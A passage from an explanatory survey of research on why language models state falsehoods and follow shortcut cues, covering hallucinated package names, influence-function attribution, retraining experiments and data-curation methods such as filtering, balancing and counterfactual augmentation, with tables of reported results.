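An error can be both Type A and Type B. A corpus might include news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites claiming he was born in Kenya.

One task asked for Python programs. Ravichander and colleagues counted an imported package as invented if it appeared in neither Python's official documentation nor its public package index. They then searched a corpus for the invented names.

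| Model | Corpus searched | Invented packages found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Ravichander and colleagues treat the names they found as Type B errors. They read some of the matching documents and found that many of the names were correct in context. Some belonged to a file in the programmer's own project, others to an outdated package or a program in another language. A model that copies such a name into a new program may be imitating the text without regard to its context. It may also be following a cue that often accompanied the name, such as the program's topic.

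Some of the names counted as errors may not be errors. The examples include "rest_framework" and "win32com", which are real modules that programmers install under other names, and "my_class" and "your_module", which look like placeholders for the user to replace. They also include "container", an ordinary English word that a plain text search would find in any large corpus. The percentages therefore don't show how often models copy false package names from their training text.

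Only OLMo's result comes from the model's own training data. The developers of the Llama and GPT models had not published theirs, so Ravichander and colleagues searched C4 and OpenWebText, two public collections of web pages, instead. A name found in these collections may well have been in the real training data, but a name missing from them could still have been there too, because the models learned from much larger collections. Using substitute data therefore weakens the Type C findings most, since they depend on text being absent.

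### Senators and impossible meetings

Another task was to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The right answer was always no, but models often said yes and named a senator who had gone to a different college. Ravichander and colleagues classified these errors as Type A if the corpus contained a Wikipedia article naming the senator's real college. Most of the Llama models' errors were Type A.

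The models had therefore probably seen the right answer in training. But a model may see a fact once or twice without learning it well enough to repeat it, so a Type A error may still come from missing knowledge. Nearly every senator has a Wikipedia article that mentions their education, so the corpus would usually contain the right fact when the model answers correctly too. To find out whether the model had learned the fact, an investigator has to ask it separately where the senator studied.

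A shortcut could also cause a Type A error, but this task suggests a simpler explanation. The question already contained the wrong college, and a model that began its answer with "yes" then had to name someone who fitted the description. Zhang, Press and colleagues used questions like these in their study of snowballing.

The third case concerned prompts about the "famous meeting" between two people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The models therefore had almost no text to copy these meetings from.

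A model asked about "the famous meeting between" two people who never met could invent one by over-generalising from the phrase, which usually introduces a real event in ordinary text. A model that relies on this cue will describe a meeting between any two famous people. The model might also invent the meeting because it is going along with the user. An investigator could ask the model whether the same two people ever met. If the inventions stop, the wording of the original request caused them, but that would not show whether the model learned to respond this way in pretraining or later.

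Some false statements have little to do with the training text. Of 100 errors in the better models' summaries of news articles, 83 came from misreading the article and 17 from adding an outside fact.

HALoGEN's three types describe where the correct and false claims appear, but a surname shortcut would come from text about other people. If the corpus correctly gives the chemist's birthplace as Argentina and never links her to Italy, her case is Type A. If the corpus doesn't mention her, her case is Type C. In both cases, a search for her name would miss the evidence for the shortcut, which is the birthplaces of the other Rossis. An investigator has to count how often the suspected cue appears with the wrong answer, as Sun and colleagues did with their trigger words. They also argue that frequent combinations of words have the largest effect on training, which would explain why a model learns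 a common association before a rare exception.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence methods don't require the investigator to choose the cue in advance. They estimate how the model's output would have changed if a particular document had been missing from its training data. The most direct way to find out is to train the model again without the document, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that doing this for each document is usually too expensive. The standard approximation is

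influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

Each *g* is a gradient, which describes how changing the model's parameters would affect its loss on one piece of text. The influence is high when training on the document makes the answer more likely. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the model's final parameters. For a model with eight billion parameters, *H* would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method uses a simplified version.

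In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied such a method, TrackStar, to a model of that size and its 160 billion tokens of training text. In one experiment, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts. To check the rankings, they trained the finished model for one more step on a highly ranked sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

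TrackStar was best at finding sentences that raised this probability, but a standard keyword search was better at finding sentences that stated the fact. Many influential passages did not contain the fact and instead reinforced the model's expectations about common names or the kind of relation in the question. An influence method might therefore find pages about other people named Rossi that a search for the chemist would miss. Chang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of ranking agreed more closely in larger models.

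In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check whether influence methods find the right text. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that contained both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. The first model learned 261 facts that the second did not, so those facts probably depended on the removed sentences.

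The influence methods had difficulty finding those sentences. On average, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both names. With K-FAC, the most consistent of the three methods across the tests, 66% mentioned only one. Some of these may have helped the model, since single names are much more common than pairs and the model can learn from them which answers are likely in general. Others were probably artefacts of the scoring, which favours very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and both were far smaller than current ones.

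In 2026, two researchers at Georgia Tech used influence methods to study which kinds of writing support a model's abilities. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they scored 5.68 million documents from Olmo 3's training data and found that literature had an unusually strong influence on the model's answers to questions about social situations. They then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its score on those questions fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category. This is some causal evidence for the influence scores, but it concerns a broad ability rather than a single answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

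### Retraining without the suspected text

The strongest evidence comes from changing the suspected text, retraining the model and checking whether the false answer disappears. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made this practical by repeating only a short stretch of pretraining. They started from saved early versions of the one- and seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models and chose facts that the models first answered correctly at the end of a particular stretch. They then replaced the relevant documents in that stretch with unrelated ones and repeated the training.

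When researchers replaced the documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, up to 4.7% of the total, the models learned fewer of the facts. But their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. It fell to that baseline only when researchers replaced every document that mentioned either part, which was 17–44% of the total.

The models may have learned the remaining facts partly from earlier training text, which the researchers did not change, or by combining information from several documents. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also treats removing every mention of the subject as the stronger test. Removing that much text can harm a model, so the study includes a control that removes random sentences mentioning neither the subjects nor the objects of the facts.

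These experiments mainly remove the sources of correct answers. Nadkarni and colleagues came closer to removing a shortcut in an experiment on gender stereotypes. They gave two models sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They selected pairs of sentences in which a model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for a profession and wrong when it did not. Then they changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender in the training documents that mentioned those professions, and repeated that stretch of training. The gap in accuracy shrank in both models, although the edits changed less than 1% of the tokens.

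This is good evidence that a link in real pretraining text can cause wrong answers. But the edits did more than remove the link, since every changed pronoun now went against the stereotype. Some comparisons used as few as 18 pairs of sentences. The experiment also covered only an early part of training, so the effect might not last.

Sindlinger and colleagues report that a model trained on unfiltered text gave the wrong capital for the Czech Republic, while its counterpart trained on filtered text correctly chose Prague. They suggest that "Warsaw" had been a strong competitor until they removed sentences about Warsaw. One would expect this result if a common association had been suppressing the correct answer. But it is a single example from a multiple-choice test, and the filter also removed sentences about many other facts.

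Ai2 (2026) describes similar work on a later stage of training. A model had become more likely to answer harmful requests, and the company Goodfire traced this to individual examples of preferred replies, then tested changes to those examples.

To investigate the error about the chemist Rossi's birthplace, an investigator could compare the original model with three retrained versions. The first would omit every document that gives her birthplace as Italy. The second would keep those documents but give different surnames to many of the Italians who share hers. The third would omit a similar amount of unrelated text as a control. If the error disappears only in the first version, the model was probably repeating a mistaken source. If it disappears only in the second, the association between her surname and Italy probably caused it.

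The investigator would also have to check that each version can still answer "Argentina" when asked directly. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaced most names in the pretraining text with placeholders, and the resulting models could answer almost no factual questions from memory. A change that crude would not work here, because it would remove both the surname cue and the knowledge the cue was supposed to be suppressing.

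Each version would need several training runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the text are partly random. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they kept both the same. They attribute the differences to small variations in how the computers divided up the work.

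## What data curation did for text-inference and image datasets

If a developer finds by retraining that a link between surnames and birthplaces caused an error, they will want to weaken that link before training the next model. This is one use of data curation, which means selecting, deleting, reweighting, rewriting or adding data before training. Researchers have tried curation longest on the datasets where they first studied shortcuts. Those datasets are small enough to edit, and researchers can use tests such as HANS to check whether a shortcut is gone. A good method raises accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, without lowering it much on the ordinary test.

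### Filtering out easy examples

AFLite, a filtering method introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), deletes the examples that a weak model can solve, on the theory that such a model must be relying on cues. Nobody has to know in advance what the cues are. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to the text-inference dataset SNLI in five steps:

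1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on a random tenth of the data, and set that tenth aside.
2. Use the fine-tuned model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the rest.
4. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were right.
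5. Delete the highest-scoring examples above a threshold, then repeat from step 3 until few examples exceed it or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

This reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. The table shows how RoBERTa then did on the HANS pairs where the word-matching rules give the wrong answer.

| Rule that fails | All 550,000 examples | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
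| Hypothesis uses only words from the premise | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from it | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Hypothesis is a complete clause from it | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Filtering improved accuracy on all three kinds of pair despite removing two-thirds of the data, but the model still got most of the last two kinds wrong. The older models in the original HANS study mostly scored below 10% on pairs like these. RoBERTa scored 88.4% on the first kind without filtering, which suggests that better pretraining can improve accuracy more than filtering does, though the older models had learned the task from a different dataset.

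A stricter filter left 92,000 examples, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Le Bras and colleagues filtered the test questions too, so this drop doesn't measure how filtering affects accuracy on the ordinary test. When they cut the data to 92,000 examples at random, accuracy fell only to 88.3%.

The filter also removes examples that are easy for reasons other than shortcut cues. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% on the original questions to 77.8% on the filtered ones. Some cues survived, since a model that saw only the hypotheses still scored 48.5%, down from 72.0% before filtering.

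For photographs, losing data hurt accuracy more than filtering helped. An image classifier trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, got 10.4% of a deliberately difficult test set right, compared with 8.5% when trained on a random 40% and 20.6% when trained on the full collection.

### Balancing the cue against the answer

Balancing requires a label for the cue in every example. The curator counts how often each value of the cue occurs with each answer, then discards examples until all combinations are equally common.

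In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested this on UrbanCars, a dataset they made by pasting cars onto backgrounds. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of the cars have a matching background, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

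After the training data was balanced for both cues, accuracy on pictures where both were misleading rose from 28.4% to 64.8%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Both cues mislead in only 0.25% of the training pictures (0.05 × 0.05), so cutting each of the four cue combinations to that size leaves about 1% of the data.

Balancing a dataset has fewer drawbacks when researchers can make balanced data instead of discarding examples. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background the model handles worst, was 73.8% when 95% of the training backgrounds matched the bird and 91.9% when half did.

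### New data sources and new cues

Combining data from two sources can create a cue that neither source had alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four public collections, treating each collection as a hospital. They compared models trained on images from one hospital with models trained on images from two, and tested all of them on both hospitals' images. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy.

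Disease rates differ between the hospitals. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. In the combined data, the hospital therefore becomes a cue for the disease. The cue is easy to learn, since a network could tell two of the hospitals from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on images where the hospital cue predicted the correct label and fell on the others, as would be expected if the models were using it.

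Compton and colleagues then discarded healthy images from the hospital where the disease was rarer until it was equally common in both. This improved accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of those models beat the ones trained on a single hospital. Balancing lowered accuracy in 26 of the other 61 comparisons, where adding the second hospital's data had helped.

They think the lost data was the likely reason. When they held the amount of data fixed, accuracy fell in 16% of tasks instead of 27%, so data loss probably explains some of the harm but not all of it.

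Many of these models were poor to begin with, and their median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16%. Discarding healthy images also makes the disease more common in training, which could make a model more likely to diagnose it. Some of the benefit from balancing may therefore have been unrelated to the hospital cue.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

A curator can also add examples in which the cue stays the same but the answer changes. For example, adding both premises about the judge and the actor, each with its correct label, would show a model that word overlap does not determine the answer. One dataset applies the same idea to pictures by pairing each question, such as "Who is wearing glasses?", with two similar pictures that have different answers.

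The edit can instead change the cue and keep the answer, for example by giving a city car a country background. On UrbanCars, this counterfactual augmentation raised accuracy from 28.4% to 77.4% on pictures where both cues were misleading. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%, because the method doesn't discard data.

Gains in text have been smaller. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a model on MultiNLI with 12 kinds of rewriting meant to leave the answer unchanged. Its accuracy on HANS, where guessing scores 50%, rose from 59.0% to 64.7%. Alavi also cites earlier studies in which counterfactual text was ineffective or harmful.

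Edits to training data can do harm when they change the right answer but not the label. Alavi tested this on bird pictures with two shortcut cues, the background and a watermark. Replacing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%, but it fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also swapped in the wrong kind of bird. Those errors made the bird a less reliable guide to the label, so the model relied more on the watermark, which the edits had not changed.

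### Removing or varying the cue in images

*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) puts a network called a lens in front of an image classifier to alter small areas that reveal the category. In one experiment, the training pictures had watermarks that revealed their category. The lens raised accuracy on clean test pictures from 52.4% to 61.0%, still well below the 78.9% of a classifier trained without watermarks. When the training pictures had no watermarks, adding the lens lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.1%.

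Removing a cue from the training data doesn't necessarily teach a model to ignore it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a model on Waterbirds pictures with plain grey backgrounds and tested it on pictures with normal backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, barely above the 73.8% for a model trained on the original pictures. The model had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, so it probably still responded to backgrounds at test time.

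Varying the cue at random works better, because the model is exposed to the cue and learns that it doesn't predict the label. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), training on random backgrounds raised accuracy by 17.3 points on pictures with random backgrounds and by 22.3 points on pictures whose backgrounds always suggested the wrong category.

Li and colleagues did the same with a cue they found in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures lowered a standard model's accuracy by 25.4 points. After they retrained the model's last layer on pictures with watermarks added at random, the drop was 5.8 points, and accuracy on the unaltered test pictures went from 76.4% to 76.3%.

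### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

The watermark experiment dealt with a single cue, but most datasets have several. Li and colleagues compare correcting them to Whac-A-Mole, because making a model rely less on one cue can make it rely more on another. The next table shows accuracy on UrbanCars, calculated from the accuracy drops they report.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
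|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Balanced for background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 96.8% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 77.4% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Balancing for the object made the model almost immune to misleading objects, but its accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background fell from 82.3% to 32.9%. Similarly, on ImageNet, altering the texture of the training pictures made the model less dependent on texture but more likely to treat a watermark as evidence of a carton.

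Alavi explains the effect with a simplified classifier that gives each feature a weight:

weight = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the fraction of training examples in which the feature agrees with the right answer. The classifier is right when the weights of the features that point to the right answer add up to more than the weights of those that point to the wrong one. Balancing a cue sets its *p* to one half, which makes its weight zero.

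Suppose a car's shape indicates the correct class 80% of the time, the background 90% and another object in the image 75%. Their log-odds weights are 1.39, 2.20 and 1.10. If only the background misleads, the total is 1.39 + 1.10 − 2.20 = 0.29, so the classifier is right. Balancing the object cue removes its weight. The total is then 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, and the classifier is wrong because the object no longer helps the car's shape outweigh the background.

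In this model, balancing another cue never makes the worst case worse, even when it harms other groups. The UrbanCars results fit this. Accuracy where both cues misled rose after every kind of balancing, although only from 28.4% to 30.7% when the object alone was balanced. Alavi also found this pattern in the bird pictures, where correcting only the watermark cue raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8% but lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Correcting both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

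Li and colleagues designed the Last Layer Ensemble in the table to handle several cues at once. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited picture, plus a classifier that sets each layer's weight. This worked well on UrbanCars, but someone had to know which cues to edit. *MiMu* (2025) presents a later method that aims to reduce multiple shortcuts rather than eliminate them, and describes the effects of their interactions as unknown.

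### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can't remove every spurious correlation without also removing what a model needs to learn. They give the example of a training set of four film reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word is a cue. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" means positive, it will misclassify "not very good".

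A curator might therefore balance pairs of words too, but this can remove patterns that a model should learn. Suppose the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input predicts the answer alone, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding every combination again with the opposite answer, which leaves nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of features up to the length of the longest document removes all the information in the dataset.

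They also doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset would be desirable. If someone asks who the US president is without giving a year, a model should assume they mean the current one. Such default assumptions are correlations that sometimes fail, and a model without them would understand much less.

The best reply is that a developer doesn't need to remove every cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some cues and improve performance on unfamiliar data. In the car example, balancing only the background is enough. In the worst remaining case, the object is misleading and the total is 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, so the car's shape still outweighs it. Balancing pairs is also a problem only if the curator balances the combination that determines the answer, which someone who understands the task wouldn't do.

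This reply works when the cue is known, but not when the data is filtered automatically, because a filter like AFLite can't distinguish a cue from a relevant feature. Making the filter stronger makes that problem worse. Filtered datasets also haven't stayed difficult for long. Accuracy on *WinoGrande* rose from 79% to 90% within a year or two, and Schwartz and Stanovsky expect stronger models to keep finding subtler cues.

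The point about default assumptions still holds despite the reply, and it is a reason to teach models when a default doesn't apply. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest adding text with negation, sarcasm and other contexts that change the usual meaning. They also suggest letting models decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The model called it positive with 99.99% confidence. For social stereotypes, however, they see good reason to stop a model from learning the default at all.

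### Training around the cue

Developers can change how the model learns from the data instead of changing the data itself. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight during training to the groups on which the model does worst. Last-layer retraining first trains the network normally, then replaces only its final layer with one trained on a small balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues compared these two methods with standard training and with data balancing. In the MultiNLI test, the cue was negation words, which often accompany contradictions.

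| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.1% | 74.9% | 82.8% | 65.9% |
| Balanced subset | Not reported | 89.1% | Not reported | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.1% | 74.7% |

Last-layer retraining works because the network has already learned to recognise the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey at test time, a model trained on ordinary Waterbirds pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7%. Its mistakes on pictures with the original backgrounds were therefore similar to a language model's errors about facts it has learned.

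Retraining only the last layer isn't always enough. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four strong cues. Retraining only its last layer on edited pictures raised worst-group accuracy to 19.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. The original network had apparently never learned enough about cats and dogs.

The product-of-experts method first trains a model on the cue alone, such as a hypothesis-only model. It then multiplies that model's probabilities by the main model's and trains the main model on the result. The main model learns little from examples where the cue already gives the right answer, but where the cue gives the wrong answer, it has to outweigh the cue-only model's prediction.

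Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports a small cost in accuracy on SNLI, from 89.3% to 89.1%. The main model's answers matched those of the hypothesis-only model 45.0% of the time, down from 49.9%. But the experiment did not multiply probabilities. It gave each example the weight

weight = 1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε)

where confidence is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gave to any label, and ε is a small constant. An example with a confidence of 40% therefore counts about four times as much as one with 99%. This reduces the weight of examples where the cue is confidently wrong as well as those where it is right, although the former are the ones that would teach the model not to trust it.

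The reported figures also conflict. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. If it were 57.7%, a main model with 89.1% accuracy would have to agree with it on at least 46.8% of the questions, more than the reported 45.0%. If it were 45.8%, even a perfect main model would agree with it on 45.8% of the questions, so agreement could hardly be expected to fall below the reported 45.0%. The result is therefore weak evidence for the method, and the model still had trouble with negation and numbers.

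In Alavi's November 2026 comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.1% with standard training, 86.3% with Group DRO, 92.2% with last-layer retraining and 94.0% with exact edits to the known cue. When other AI models had to find the cue and make the edits, accuracy was only 80.0%. On a test of hair colour in which gender was the cue, these automatic edits did slightly worse than standard training. Across the datasets where Alavi could check the backgrounds, only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had actually changed the background.

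### When curation worked

The large improvements came when researchers knew what the cue was. A training set alone is not always enough to tell which feature to trust, because the same images could arise whether the background is a coincidence or the feature that matters. On UrbanCars, when researchers knew about only one of the two cues, correcting for it made the other more harmful.

Most methods also needed labels for the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues note that even methods that don't train on such labels almost always use them to choose their settings. Last-layer retraining used labels for only a small set of examples, yet it matched or beat more elaborate methods on several tests.

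The data also had to contain enough counterexamples. On Waterbirds, standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% when half the backgrounds were mismatched, 73.8% when 5% were, and 38.4% when none were. A handful may not be enough for a large model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that such a model may memorise the exceptions instead of learning the relevant feature.

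Counterexamples quickly become scarce as the number of cues grows. In the experiment with cats and dogs, each of the four cues was right 95% of the time. Among 8,000 training pictures, the expected number in which all four were wrong was 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05, so there was probably none. Group DRO had almost no counterexamples to give more weight to, and its worst-group accuracy was 34.4%. Editing the pictures to create the missing counterexamples raised worst-group accuracy to 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% the network could reach from the animals alone.

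## Curating pretraining text

In image datasets, balancing worked best when researchers knew the cue and had labelled it in every example. Pretraining text has trillions of words and no such labels. Developers can still delete, rewrite, label or add documents, but each kind of edit weakens only some cues.

### Deleting false or low-quality text

Deleting false statements helps with imitated falsehoods, because a model can't copy a myth about knuckle-cracking that isn't in its training data. It doesn't remove the surname cue, because every statement about the invented people in the surname experiment was true.

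False documents can change what a model says. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on text with planted false answers. At a dose of 1,000, the models chose the planted answer to a direct question at least 95.8% of the time.

Some errors do more damage than others. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was

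share = P(correct solution) / [P(correct solution) + P(all the possible wrong solutions)]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it somewhat favored correct solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, which shows no such preference. Three smaller models did not favor correct solutions in either case. Correct solutions were favored over those following one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

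Small models trained on maths problems are only a rough guide to web text, but if the same pattern holds there, curators gain most by deleting falsehoods that many documents repeat consistently, such as popular myths. Random errors partly cancel out, though the model in the maths experiment still gave 41% of the probability to wrong solutions.

Developers can't check trillions of words for truth, so they usually train a classifier to pick out high-quality documents. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Keeping only the top 70% of documents raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 35.2% to 37.8%. Training on 50% more unselected text raised the score by the same amount. The starting text had already passed through the same classifier, which probably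 limited the gain from selection. The researchers also trained each model only once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so a difference of two or three points could be chance.

A quality classifier scores documents on how they are written, so it may keep a polished article that repeats a myth and delete accurate text because of its spelling. It also keeps encyclopedia articles about Italians named Rossi, which are among the best sources of the cue linking that surname to Italian nationality.

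### Removing duplicates

Duplicate documents make an association look stronger than it is. If 500 websites carry the same news story about one Italian named Rossi, the training data contains 500 pairings of the surname with Italy that all come from one person. Deleting the copies fixes this. But deduplication keeps 500 articles about 500 different Italians named Rossi, because they are not duplicates.

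Keeping only one copy of every text may also go too far, because a model may need to see a rare fact a few times to learn it. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating a text improved what models learned from it for up to about 20 exposures, after which performance levelled off and then fell sharply.

In *KSHSeek*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that ran the surname experiment, prune examples that are merely similar. They aim to reduce what they call knowledge-shortcut errors. For example, many chatbots said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which the researchers attribute to software version numbers and book sections, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

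One study combined four sets of questions with short passages, on science, finance, general trivia and basketball. For each science example, an algorithm found the 50 most similar examples in the other sets, using two measures of shared words. It then deleted some of the examples that appeared most often in these lists or had the highest similarity scores. This removed 189 of 47,132 examples, about 0.5% of each of the other three sets.

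After fine-tuning on the pruned data, a model with 774 million parameters made 6.5% fewer knowledge-shortcut errors, and its answers were otherwise about as close to the correct ones as before. The method did little for a model with 124 million parameters. The researchers also report some improvement in models trained from scratch on these small datasets, but the gains were most consistent in fine-tuning. They recommend using the method for fine-tuning, partly because comparing every example with the others would take too long on a pretraining corpus.

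The way the researchers counted errors weakens even this modest result. They counted an answer as a knowledge-shortcut error if it contained a word that was missing from the passage and the question but present in similar examples from other sets. In one case the correct answer was "accessory organs", the model wrote "adrenal and pancreatic gland", and the word "gland" occurred in similar trivia examples. This suggests a shortcut, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the cue. They also used the same kind of similarity to choose which examples to delete and which errors to count, so part of the drop may come from the measurement. According to their description, an error counted only if the answer also varied when they asked again. That would exclude the stable errors that a strong cue produces, although one of their formulas sets the opposite condition.

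Wang and colleagues write in their paper on the surname experiment that this kind of pruning works only in particular contexts and that its effect on strong correlations is unclear.

Similarity pruning can make a shortcut worse. The two text-inference premises about the judge and the actor contain the same words, so a filter based on shared words would delete one of them and remove the contrast that shows the overlap rule is wrong. KSHSeek compares examples only across datasets, which avoids some of these deletions.

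### Evening out how often facts appear

Evening out how often names or answers appear in pretraining text can weaken a model's preference for the common ones. When Chan and colleagues made countries appear about equally often, their small models' early preference for frequent names faded.

Curating pretraining text can also help a model memorise more facts. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, show that when the facts in the training text contain more information than a model can hold, it learns fewer of them than its capacity allows. The loss is greater when a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. They use only the training loss to select text, limiting the number of facts and making their frequencies more even. A model with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on Wikipedia text selected this way, memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people,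 places and other entities as it did with standard training. This was as many as a model with 1.3 billion parameters memorised from the full text.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a simple explanation of why less text can help. If *M* facts have to share *B* bits of memory equally, each gets *B*/*M* bits. Identifying one of 100 equally likely birthplaces takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. A memory of 40,000 bits can therefore hold the birthplaces of 6,000 people in full, but with 10,000 people it has only 4 bits for each, too few to identify any birthplace. This loss occurs only if the model has to spread its memory over everything it reads. The extra text would do no harm to a model that stored 6,000 birthplaces and ignored the rest.

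*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) predicts that curation should most help facts near the limit of what a model can recall, because a little more text about them may be enough for the model to recall them. For very rare facts, it recommends looking them up instead. These predictions come from comparing finished models, and the paper calls for controlled pretraining to test whether a fact's frequency in the training text is what causes a model to recall it.

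A model that memorises more facts has fewer gaps in its knowledge, but such gaps are a different problem from following a cue. In the surname experiment, every person appeared equally often, and the models still learned to answer based on surnames. Pruning also removes facts, and a model that has never read where someone was born may guess from the surname.

Selecting text by its loss also risks removing the examples that go against a cue. Once a model has learned the surname rule, it has a low loss on text about people who fit the rule and a high loss on text about exceptions, so a filter that dropped high-loss text as noise would delete the exceptions.

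### Rewriting facts in varied wording

If every statement about birthplaces has the same sentence form, the form can become a cue. Rewriting some of the statements in other forms weakens that cue. Shaib and colleagues call for varied sentence forms within each subject area, since a corpus can have great variety overall and still use one form for geography and another for cookery.

Varied wording also makes facts easier for models to use. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models fine-tuned to answer questions could recall a fact only if the pretraining text had stated it in several ways. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained repeatedly on the same statement of a fact showed a large accuracy gap on new questions about it. Training on restatements, questions and implications narrowed the gap to 3–4 points.

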